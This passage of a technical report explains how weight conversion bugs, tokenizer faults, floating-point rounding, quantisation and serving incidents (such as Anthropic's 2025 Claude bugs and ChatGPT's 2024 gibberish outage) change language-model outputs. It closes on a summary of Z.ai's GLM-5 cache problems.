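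Processed and raw weights produce the same text, apart from rounding, but can lead to different explanations of it. Direct logit attribution measures how much each part of a network contributed to a token by multiplying that part's output by the token's output row. With raw weights, this calculation leaves out γ unless the researcher includes it by hand. It also counts amounts added equally to every logit, which don't affect the probabilities. If an attention head adds 5.0 to the logit of "Paris" and 4.9 to every other logit, the raw figure is 5.0, while the centred figure is about 0.1. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* therefore recommends processed weights for attribution and for measuring the size of the residual stream, and raw weights for checking logits against the original model.

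Removing a head can also give different results with converted weights than with raw ones. Some models add a constant bias to each head's values, and because attention proportions sum to one, this adds a constant to the layer's output. TransformerLens can move these constants into one bias for the whole layer. If a researcher then sets a head's result to zero, its constant remains, whereas with raw weights it would disappear too.

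Before version 3.0, TransformerLens processed weights by default. It now keeps them raw unless the user asks for processing. A user who runs an old script after upgrading can therefore attribute an error to different parts of the same model than before.

### Which faults can be undone exactly

The usual fix is to convert the original checkpoint again, if it is available. Li and colleagues studied the harder case in which it isn't, mainly to see whether an AI agent could diagnose and repair the fault blind. They divided faults into three groups. Preprocessing faults change the image before the model receives it, conversion faults change the stored weights, and output-convention faults change how the program numbers or scales the results.

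Let f_θ(z) be the correct output for image *z* with weights θ. A preprocessing fault τ changes the image and a fault φ changes the weights, including the order of rows in the last layer, so the system computes f_φ(θ)(τ(z)). Editing the weights can undo the fault exactly if some change Δ makes

f_(φ(θ)+Δ)(τ(z)) = f_θ(z)

for every image the system will meet.

| Group | Fault | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|
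| Preprocessing | Colours inverted, or red and blue exchanged | The opposite change, folded into the first layer |
| Conversion | Kernels flipped, or two blocks exchanged | The same operation again |
| Conversion | Input channels in an unknown order | The right order, which someone must first work out |
| Conversion | Normalisation statistics reset to 0 and 1 | Only the original values |
| Output convention | Classes shifted by one place | A shift back |
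| Output convention | Box coordinates in the order (y, x, h, w) | The same exchange again |
| Output convention | A constant added to one class's score | Subtracting the constant |

Flipping a kernel twice restores it, so if φ is the flip, φ(φ(θ)) = θ. If θ′ is the faulty set of weights, the repair is Δ = φ(θ′) − θ′. Li and colleagues also count wrong axis orders as errors that can be undone by repeating them, which is true for a transposed square matrix but not for every case. If a program transposes a matrix with rows (a, b, c) and (d, e, f), then reads the numbers back in the old shape, the rows become (a, d, b) and (e, c, f). Repeating this gives (a, e, d) and (c, b, f) instead of the original rows, so the repair has to be the inverse operation.

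Inverting an image's colours changes each value *x*, between 0 and 1, to 1 − x. The model normally receives z = (x − m)/s, where *m* and *s* are the usual mean and spread of pixel values. It now receives z′ = (1 − x − m)/s, and so

z = −z′ + (1 − 2m)/s

The true input is a scaled and shifted copy of the input the model receives, just as a LayerNorm output is a scaled and shifted copy of x̂, so the same algebra folds the correction into the first layer. The correction is exact for vision models that cut the image into separate patches. It is slightly wrong at the edges in models that surround the image with zeros, because the fault did not invert those zeros.

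A scrambled channel order can also be reversed exactly, but 256 channels have about 10^507 possible orders, so the repairer must match channels by their statistics, and every mismatch leaves some damage. Resetting the normalisation statistics is worse because it erases the original values. The agents in this study estimated new values from fresh images and recovered only 59 to 72 per cent of the detector's lost score.

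Similarly, in *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair* (Aluguvelly, 2026), an AI agent restored all of one model's rescaled weights to their exact original values but none of the weights with added noise. To restore the rescaled weights, it used traces that a real fault might not leave.

### The Gemma errors of 2024

Several programs ran Google's first Gemma models slightly incorrectly soon after their release in early 2024. Daniel and Michael (2024), who run the fine-tuning software maker Unsloth, investigated because the loss values did not match. *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* lists the differences they found.

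| Part of the calculation | What the weights expect | The mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | A special start marker | Leaving it out |
| Scale of the embeddings | √3072 rounded to 55.5 | Using 55.4256 |
| Normalisation weights | 32-bit arithmetic | Rounding to 16 bits too early |
| Token positions | Whole numbers | Storing them in bf16 |
| Activation function | An approximate version of GELU | The exact version |

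The fix in each case was to follow the middle column. For the embeddings and the activation function, that means using the less accurate number. GELU is the nonlinear function inside the feed-forward layers, and its exact and approximate versions differ by less than 0.001 at any input. According to the notes on a talk by Daniel Han from AI Engineer (2024), the exact version is still wrong for weights trained with the approximation.

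Most of these errors would, at worst, slightly reduce the model's overall performance. Leaving out the start marker had a more visible effect. When the brothers tested the model with a knock-knock joke, it answered "Gemma who?" with the marker but repeated "Knock knock" without it.

The position error affected tokens late in a long text, while short prompts worked normally. With seven fraction bits, bf16 can represent every whole number up to 256, but only every second one from there to 512 and every thirty-second one between 4,096 and 8,192. Unsloth found that Hugging Face's Transformers library rounded positions 8,189, 8,190 and 8,191 all to 8,192, so the model could not distinguish the order of neighbouring words there. Version 4.38.2 of the library fixed the error.

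### Conversion faults since then

Gemma models store each normalisation weight γ as *w*, its difference from 1. Ceramic AI explains that floating-point numbers are most precise near zero, while these weights tend to lie near 1. In bf16, a γ of 1.002 would round to exactly 1, but a *w* of 0.002 is stored almost exactly. vLLM therefore multiplies by 1 + *w* when it runs a Gemma model.

llama.cpp's converter has a different convention and adds the 1 before it writes the GGUF file. When vLLM loaded a converted Gemma 2 model, it added another, so every weight became γ + 1. This is a different distortion from applying γ twice. A weight of 1 doubles, a weight of 0.1 becomes eleven times too large, and a weight of 10 grows by only a tenth.

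The model failed completely. *[Bugfix] Apply RMSNorm weight correction for Gemma2 GGUF models* reports gibberish that mixed Arabic, Chinese, Cyrillic, Greek and Latin characters, and in another test only padding tokens. The error affected all 105 normalisation layers. vLLM already had a correction for Gemma 3 but not for Gemma 2. kitaekatt, a vLLM contributor, first proposed subtracting the extra 1 on loading. A maintainer suggested using ordinary normalisation for GGUF files instead, which gives the same result without changing the weights.

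In *[Bugfix] Consolidate Gemma2/3 GGUF fixes for correctness on Blackwell* (2026), kitaekatt combined this fix with three others for converted Gemma models:

- vLLM read the compressed bytes of the embedding table as ordinary numbers, which also produced gibberish. The fix passes the compression settings to that table.
- The program could take the number of the token that ends an answer from the wrong place, so the model might not stop. The fix reads it from the GGUF file.
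- Some files lacked entries that the loader expected, which stopped it with an error. The fix skips them.

With all four fixes, the converted Gemma 2 model solved 43.9 per cent of a set of programming problems. The third fix is the riskiest because a loader that skips missing entries could also skip a missing matrix, although the missing entry in kitaekatt's example is only a label for the compression type.

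A missing setting can do as much harm as a wrong weight. Gemma 2 limits its attention scores by replacing each score *s* with c · tanh(s/c), which can never exceed *c*. kitaekatt found that Transformers did not read this limit from GGUF files, so models ran with an incorrect default value. The fix was to make vLLM read the limit itself. Unsloth reports that omitting the limit only somewhat affected the loss of the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights, but that the 27-billion version needed it.

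A wrong setting also affected GLM-4.7-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Unsloth's *GLM-4.7-Flash* reports that llama.cpp specified a softmax for the router's scores when the model needed a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−s), which converts each score separately. Suppose two chosen experts have scores of 2 and 1, and the model rescales their shares to sum to one. The first expert's share is 55 per cent with a sigmoid and 73 per cent with a softmax. Each expert's weights are intact, but the model combines their outputs in the wrong proportions. Users saw repetitive loops and poor answers. llama.cpp corrected the setting in January 2026, and users had to download the converted files again.

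### Tokenizer faults that affect only some text

A tokenizer fault leaves the weights and arithmetic intact but gives the model token sequences that were rare or absent in its training data. In 2025, Microsoft released its Phi-4 model with errors in the tokenizer's definition and in the template that formats conversations. These errors explained the stray end-of-turn markers that Willison had noticed in the model's answers (*Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*). Unsloth published corrected files.

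The narrowest documented case concerns Gemma and Gemma 2 in llama.cpp, which split HTML tags and runs of spaces incorrectly until 2024. *llama : fix pre-tokenization of non-special added tokens* corrected this, but users had to convert their models again. Tags and runs of spaces are rare in ordinary prose but common in web pages and indented code, so a user could easily have concluded that the conversion had damaged the model's ability to program. The developers did not report how much worse its code was.

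Llama 3 had a similar problem with its pre-tokenizer, the rule that cuts text into rough pieces before the tokenizer divides them further. Early converted files did not record which rule to use. In April 2024, ggerganov (2024), the creator of llama.cpp, added a field for it, along with tests of how the program splits numbers. In *Have these quants had their pre-tokenizer fixed?*, smcleod posted a log in which llama.cpp warns that an older file will give worse output and recommends converting the model again.

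Arithmetic is an obvious place for this fault to appear, because splitting a number differently changes which digits are grouped together in the model's input. In *Anyone experiences quality degrade for math question?*, a user reports that a converted Llama 3 model gave 3333 + 777 as 11110. The correct answer is 4110, and 11110 is the sum of 3333 and 7777, as if the input had contained an extra 7. This is consistent with a fault in how the program split the numbers, which another participant suggested. But the user had also typed the question without the model's conversation template, and later attributed the difference to the template.

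## Can rounding alone change a particular answer?

Rounding can change a particular answer even when every weight is intact and the chip works correctly, but normally only where the model was already close to giving a different answer. The software rounds the values it calculates, and the result can vary from run to run. Quantisation rounds the weights themselves, which has the same effect on every run and can reduce performance in some languages much more than in others.

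### The order of addition

In bf16, there is no number between 256 and 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which lies exactly halfway, and the standard rule for halfway cases rounds it to 256. The order of addition therefore matters:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Both lines are correct bf16 arithmetic. Mathematicians call addition associative because the grouping makes no difference, but floating-point addition isn't associative in any format.

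Each logit in MiniMax's M2 is a sum of 3,072 products, which a program can group in a huge number of ways. GPUs usually keep the running total in 32 bits and round it to 16 when they store the result, so most differences are far smaller than in this example. Still, a tiny difference in the total can change the stored value to the next bf16 number, and this can happen in every layer. Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the resulting disturbance in six model families. It was 8 (2^3) times as large in bf16 as in float16, and 8,192 (2^13) times as large in float16 as in the 32-bit format, as expected from formats with 7, 10 and 23 fraction bits.

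### Close calls between two tokens

Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so if two tokens have exact logits of 12.04 and 12.06, both round to 12.0625. Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, so without rounding it would pick the second. After rounding, the two tokens tie, and the choice depends on a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the token with the lower ID. Either choice is almost equally likely under the model's own probabilities, since a logit difference of 0.02 makes one token only 2 per cent more probable than the other.

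Such ties are fairly common. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 19 models on several kinds of text and found an exact tie for first place at a median of 1.16 per cent of steps, or about one token in 86.

Rounding can also change an answer when two words are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which one model chose different words in two runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91. In the other, "have" had 46.65 and "know" 46.64. These probabilities imply a logit gap of 0.125 in the first run, which is one bf16 step for logits between 16 and 32, and practically no gap in the second. One rounding step is enough to explain the different word.

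### From one token to a different answer

Once one token changes, the model is continuing a different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a clear example. The researchers gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses split further at later tokens where the top candidates had nearly equal scores.

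Long answers contain more near-ties between possible next tokens. Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, ran the small model Qwen3-0.6B on one GPU and changed only how the software grouped the work. Padding the prompt with filler tokens changed 68 per cent of answers within 128 tokens, and running four prompts together changed 69 per cent. Having the model check several guessed tokens in one pass changed 32 per cent of answers by the 64th token and 60 per cent by the 128th. Repeating the original procedure changed none.

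On school mathematics problems alone, the guessing method changed 41 per cent of answers. If later tokens are as likely to change as earlier ones, about 98 per cent of thousand-token answers would change somewhere. On multiple-choice science questions, where the model had to explain its answer, the method changed 74 to 81 per cent of answers. Close calls were about twice as common there as in the mathematics answers.

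Rounding can change the text a model writes without changing whether its answer is correct. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared bf16 with float16 on programming problems. Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical code in only 26.2 per cent of cases, but the two versions both passed or both failed in 97.6 per cent. Results changed more often in mathematics. Out of 100 problems, the model solved nine only in bf16 and ten only in float16, although its overall accuracy was almost the same, at 27 and 28 per cent respectively. For Llama-3.2-3B, a stronger model on this test, only 2 per cent of results changed between right and wrong. Digits were eight times as common among the changed tokens as elsewhere, so the effects of rounding may well look like a specific weakness in arithmetic.

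### Why the same prompt can meet different rounding

Thinking Machines Lab traces differences between repeated runs of a language model to changes in the batch, the set of requests that a server processes together. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time. The popular explanation, that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive, is therefore mostly wrong for language models.

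The server runs each operation with a GPU program called a kernel. With a large batch, a kernel can give each core whole sums to calculate. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts. In the example above, one core working from left to right would get 256. If one core took the 256 and another added the two 1s, the combined result would be 258. The user can't see how busy the server is, so the output seems to vary at random.

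In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in the serving program SGLang. Changing only the server load changed the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They also note that the grouping depends on how much of a text the model reads at once and how much it processes token by token. This is one reason reading a prompt from the cache can give different results from recomputing it.

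The type and number of GPUs also matter, because they change which kernels run and how the software divides the sums. Yuan and colleagues tested four models in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. This table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, and MATH500, a broader set of mathematics problems.

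| Model | AIME'24, bf16 | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, bf16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The figure of 9.15 amounts to fewer than three problems, since AIME'24 has only 30. The two DeepSeek models vary more because they write out long chains of reasoning. In bf16, over 90 per cent of the first model's MATH500 answers differed somewhere from one configuration to another, compared with 2.2 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic.

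### The cost of repeatable output

Calculating everything in 32 bits roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting each one to 32 bits just before use. This method used 34 per cent less memory than full 32-bit operation, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged.

Thinking Machines Lab instead wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, when attending to 1,000 earlier tokens, the kernels always split them into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, rather than dividing them evenly among however many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with Qwen3-8B, the time for 1,000 short requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds.

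SGLang adopted these kernels within weeks, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar option for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. The slowdown can still be large. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output forced its whole batch through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56 per cent. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own system, which keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from influencing which one runs, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the shape of the batch, with an overhead of 5.4 to 6.9 per cent. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for both training and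 use with minimal overhead.

Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different GPU types. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) removes this difference too, by restricting the calculation to one standardised operation that every chip rounds the same way.

Repeatable output isn't necessarily more accurate. When two possible outputs have nearly equal scores, rounding may put the wrong one ahead. With a batch-invariant kernel, that error would recur whenever someone entered the same prompt, just like a learned error or one caused by a damaged weight.

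### One large weight can coarsen its neighbours

A simple 4-bit quantisation scheme stores each weight as a whole number of steps from −7 to 7, and sets the step size so that the largest weight in a group is seven steps from zero. The table shows a group of five weights before and after its largest weight is multiplied by ten.

| Original weight | Stored with a step of 0.03 | Stored with a step of 0.30 |
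|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.14 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 |
| −0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |
| −0.21, or −2.10 with the outlier | −0.21 | −2.10 |

The outlier keeps its exact value, but three of its neighbours are rounded to zero and the fourth nearly doubles. Real groups are larger. Those in Felicio's experiments with simple rounding had 128 weights each, so one outlier could make the rounding coarser for the other 127. Reducing the outlier before rounding would keep the steps small, but losing one large weight can do a lot of harm, as the super weights described earlier show.

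Rounding the weights is processing that works as intended. In this scheme, it changes each weight by at most half a step, and integer weights withstand random bit flips better than bf16 weights do. But unlike the error from rounding calculated values, this error is the same on every run, whatever the batch or GPU.

### The average can hold while answers change

Felicio studied 802 copies of the 19 models, altered by quantisation, by removing weights or layers, or by adding noise. The best predictor of changed tokens was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the original and altered probabilities:

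TV = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|

The share of steps at which the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation. So if quantisation moves, on average, 3 per cent of the probability from some tokens to others, the most likely token changes at roughly 3 per cent of steps.

If the original model scores two answers almost equally, rounding that swaps their order can correct a mistake about as easily as cause one, so overall accuracy may hardly change. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reviews earlier work on 4-bit models, which found that accuracy losses occurred disproportionately on questions where the original model already had low confidence.

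Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, found that 4-bit weights changed 265 of 9,000 answers to questions about images but barely changed accuracy. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that between 13 and 21 per cent of responses on three tests changed even where the overall bias scores did not differ significantly. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) found models that kept the same accuracy but got different questions right. A user who finds that a quantised model fails on a question the original answered correctly may therefore have found one of many changed answers, and could easily overlook the questions that only the quantised model gets right.

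### Some languages lose more

The losses do not always cancel out. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), 4-bit weights lowered English scores by at most 5.4 per cent, but scores in Hindi, Yoruba and some other languages fell much more. Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6 per cent in Hindi and Yoruba on a test where guessing would score 10 per cent, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

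Translation shows the same pattern. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) found that 4-bit weights lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, by 0.3 points for translation from French to English and 1.5 from Japanese, but by 7.7 from Bengali and 9.7 from Malayalam. It also found that the lower a language's score was before quantisation, the more it lost. Close calls could explain at least part of this. If the model's top options are more often nearly tied in Malayalam, the same disturbance will change more of its choices there.

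Much of the rounding error appears to be common to all languages rather than located in separate weights for each, although it affects some languages more than others. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) quantised two models to three bits, which harmed non-Latin scripts most, and then trained a small correction for each language. These corrections reversed 70 to 83 per cent of the rise in perplexity in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean. But on one of the models, a single correction shared by all languages did nearly as well on average. Compared with the shared correction, the separate ones did 3 to 9 points better in languages distant from English and 16 points worse in French.

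Quantisation can thus harm a model's performance in one language and leave another nearly intact, and this effect is well documented. Running the same prompts on the unquantised weights will show whether quantisation caused the errors.

### Close calls and clear preferences

Rounding can change which token is preferred only by closing the gap between the highest logit and another token's logit. If rounding changes no logit by more than ε, it cannot close a gap larger than 2ε. Ordinary rounding keeps ε small, so it can change the preferred token only when the two logits were already close.

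A precision bug, which is a mistake in how a program uses number formats, can overturn a model's clear preference for one token. Examples include the rounding of token positions in Gemma and the mixed-precision fault in the service for Anthropic's Claude models that kept the most likely token from being chosen. Du and colleagues may have found a related problem in Qwen2.5-7B, whose bf16 and float16 answers diverged at the first token on every prompt. They suspect its bf16 training is the cause. Near-ties between tokens are unlikely to explain such a consistent result, but overflow might, because float16 can't hold numbers above 65,504.

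To test whether rounding alone could have changed an answer, one can compare a gap between logits with the noise between healthy runs that use different batch sizes, padding and GPUs. The gap is measured at the first position where the suspect run and the reference run choose different tokens, because after that the two runs are continuing different texts. It is the reference run's highest logit minus its logit for the token that the suspect run chose. After ordinary rounding, that token is usually the runner-up, so the gap is the margin between the top two logits.

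For Qwen3-0.6B, Khan and R measured how much rounding could raise a rival token's logit relative to the preferred token's, and found it was at most 0.375 at about 99 per cent of positions. At the 296 places where two runs first chose different tokens, the margin between the top two tokens was never above 0.375. Its median was 0.125, compared with 3.12 over all positions. Rounding would therefore be enough to explain why a suspect run of this model chose a token 0.125 below the top. If the run chose a token 4.5 below, which is 90 times less likely than the top token in the reference run, something else must be wrong.

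The threshold has to be measured on the model under test, because rounding can have larger effects in a mixture of experts, where it may change which experts run. M3's log-probabilities changed by up to 1.8, which would be suspicious in Qwen3-0.6B but is hard to interpret without a measure of M3's normal noise.

A small gap also doesn't prove that the weights are sound, because a slightly damaged weight can overturn close calls too. The only way to tell is to check whether, over many tokens, more close calls are overturned than rounding alone would cause. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) averages the gap over a model's whole output, and gives both runs the same random numbers so that the method also works with random sampling. For Llama-3.1-8B, this distinguished 4-bit weights from harmless rounding almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

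The average gap is less useful for detecting rare errors. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, for 1 per cent of tokens, chose at random between the two most likely candidates. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap could not distinguish this bug from the normal differences between GPU types, but a score that gave more weight to rare, large gaps could. A localised error is also likely to produce a few large gaps among thousands of normal tokens, so anyone looking for one should examine the largest gaps individually.

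## Which serving faults have damaged the output of deployed models?

Several AI companies have publicly explained why a deployed model began to give bad answers. The causes include requests sent to the wrong servers, errors in choosing tokens, mixed-up caches and badly formatted prompts. None of the companies blamed a corrupted weight, although some symptoms were narrow enough to suggest one.

### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

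Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* is the most detailed account of such faults. Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and offers them through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs affected parts of this system at the same time.

One fault was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a new context window of a million tokens (the context window is the longest text a model can process at once). At first, this affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the servers, sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 per cent of requests. About 30 per cent of the people using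 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's service, the error affected 0.18 per cent of requests at its peak.

The routing was also "sticky": follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers handled short requests badly. The cause may be the position encoding, which developers often stretch to fit longer texts, sometimes making the model worse at short ones.

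The second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the TPU servers. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and obvious syntax errors in code. A damaged output row could also push a Thai token into English text, but it would keep favouring that same token rather than various ones.

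Willison's blog post *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early notice in which Anthropic blamed a software rollout for 56.5 hours of poor output from Opus 4.1, ending on 28 August. The dates match those of the TPU misconfiguration, which affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic seems to have removed the fault from Opus 4.1 five days before Sonnet 4.

### A workaround that hid a deeper bug

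The third bug was in a compiler, and its history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, where a model should always choose that token. The models computed probabilities in bf16, but the part of the TPU that processed them works natively in 32 bits. The compiler, XLA, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time, so steps that should have agreed on the most probable token ran at different precisions.

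As a simplified example of how a token can vanish this way, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.5013. One step finds the maximum in 32-bit arithmetic and gets 0.5013. Another step holds the probabilities in bf16, where 0.5013 rounds to 0.5, and keeps only tokens that reach the maximum. Since 0.5 is less than 0.5013, it discards the top token. This can happen even when the second most likely token has a much lower probability.

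Anthropic added a workaround for temperature zero. In late August 2025 it fixed the mismatch by rewriting the code that selects tokens, and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in an operation called approximate top-k.

Top-k finds the *k* most probable tokens. Claude's probabilities are spread over many chips, which makes an exact search slow, so Anthropic used a faster version that could make mistakes among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, a compiler bug made it return completely wrong results, and it could drop the most probable token.

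Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 97 per cent, "Lyon" 2 per cent and everything else 1 per cent. Removing "Paris" raises the probability of "Lyon" to 67 per cent. The damage is therefore worst where the model was most certain, and a user could mistake it for a gap in the model's knowledge.

Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after, and even on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after reading user reports that fitted the bug. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. The company then switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some other operations to 32 bits.

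### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bugs

Before deploying a change, Anthropic runs benchmarks and tries the change on a small group of servers. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not change the final score. The benchmark scores were noisy, and privacy rules limited the engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

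Errors on a small share of requests are also hard to detect in an average score. If the wrong servers lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points on 0.8 per cent of requests, the overall score would fall by 0.24 points. Chance typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by more than a point. A test whose requests bypassed the faulty router would show no fall.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working software from broken software, and it planned to run them continuously on the live service. It also added a check for unexpected characters and began work on better tools for investigating users' reports. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), described two of the problems on 9 September, five weeks after the routing error began and several days after Anthropic fixed that error on its own service.

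### Wrong tokens from OpenAI

OpenAI had a more obvious failure in February 2024, when ChatGPT wrote nonsense for several hours. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) describes replies with nonexistent words and incomplete sentences. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind* (2024) quotes a reply that mentions a "mind-ocean jello" and then repeats "Happy listening!" over and over.

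According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation introduced a bug into the step that chooses token numbers. The kernels returned wrong results in certain GPU configurations, and the model chose "slightly wrong numbers". Tokens with neighbouring numbers are often unrelated, so a slightly wrong number can produce an unrelated word.

A narrower fault affected Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports the results of an internal investigation that followed complaints that the agent was getting worse. Some answers had switched language mid-sentence, in one case from English to Korean. The team traced this to a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the model's choice of tokens so that its output follows a required format. The bug produced token sequences that were unusual for the model and affected fewer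 than 0.25 per cent of sessions.

The investigators also tested each type of hardware and compared user retention across types. Some older machines performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed them. Tibo doesn't say what was wrong with them, so they might have had defective chips, different kernels or just different rounding. The team attributed the complaints to a mixture of small problems and shifts in behaviour over time, and found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. For example, a growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has nearly filled its context window and continues from the summary. In tests, the model did worse the more often a session was compacted.

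Unwanted language switches have come from a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPUs, a sampling bug at OpenAI and, in Huang and colleagues' experiments, random bit flips. Such a switch alone is therefore weak evidence about whether the weights for either language are damaged.

### When only the product changes

A model can also seem to get worse when its weights and arithmetic are both fine. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the products around the model:

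- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium on 4 March and reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. It should have done so only once. Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April, a new instruction told the model to keep its text short. One evaluation later showed a 3 per cent drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

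People who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected, which helps rule out the weights as the cause if both routes lead to the same servers. The bug that deleted reasoning was again hard to reproduce, partly because an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

### The same weights on different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can host the model, and results can differ considerably between hosts. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI received many reports of odd benchmark scores for its K2 Thinking model. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company attributes a large share of them to wrong decoding settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. But one benchmark also showed a stark difference between Moonshot's own service and other companies',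 and further tests found that such differences were widespread. Moonshot now publishes a set of tests for hosts, including long mathematics problems meant to expose cache bugs that short tests miss.

The damage from a serving fault can look narrow. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* tested how well an earlier K2 model made tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something. On 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 successful calls and vLLM produced only 218. Someone who saw just those numbers might have concluded that the weights for tool calling were damaged.

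There were three causes, all in the text around the model:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often just continued the conversation as plain text. When the investigator built the prompt by hand and sent it to the same model, most of the failures disappeared.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the prompt template then inserted the programming code for that list into the prompt.
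- The program that reads tool calls rejected valid ones if their labels departed slightly from the official format. The model sometimes copied such labels from earlier messages.

After corrections to the model's template, the number of successful calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls still failed, often because the model called tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot, the model's developer, blocks such calls on its service by restricting which tokens the model can generate, and vLLM had no equivalent. So part of the original gap came from a weakness in the model that Moonshot's service had hidden.

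Hosts may also change the weights deliberately. In *Smaller, faster, safer*, Cloudflare says it runs GLM 5.2 with 8-bit weights while reading the prompt and 4-bit weights while writing the answer, so a single reply uses two versions of the model. Scores on the published tests were within 0.8 points of the 8-bit version's. But the named tests cover mathematics, science and general knowledge, and quantisation can cause much larger losses in some languages than in English.

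### One request's data in another's cache

Z.ai's GLM-5 model produced garbled text, repetition and rare characters during long programming tasks. SOURCE // NEWS's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* summarises the company's explanation. The engineers could reproduce the problem only after they imitated the live service and increased the load. It then appeared in three to five of every 10,000 requests.

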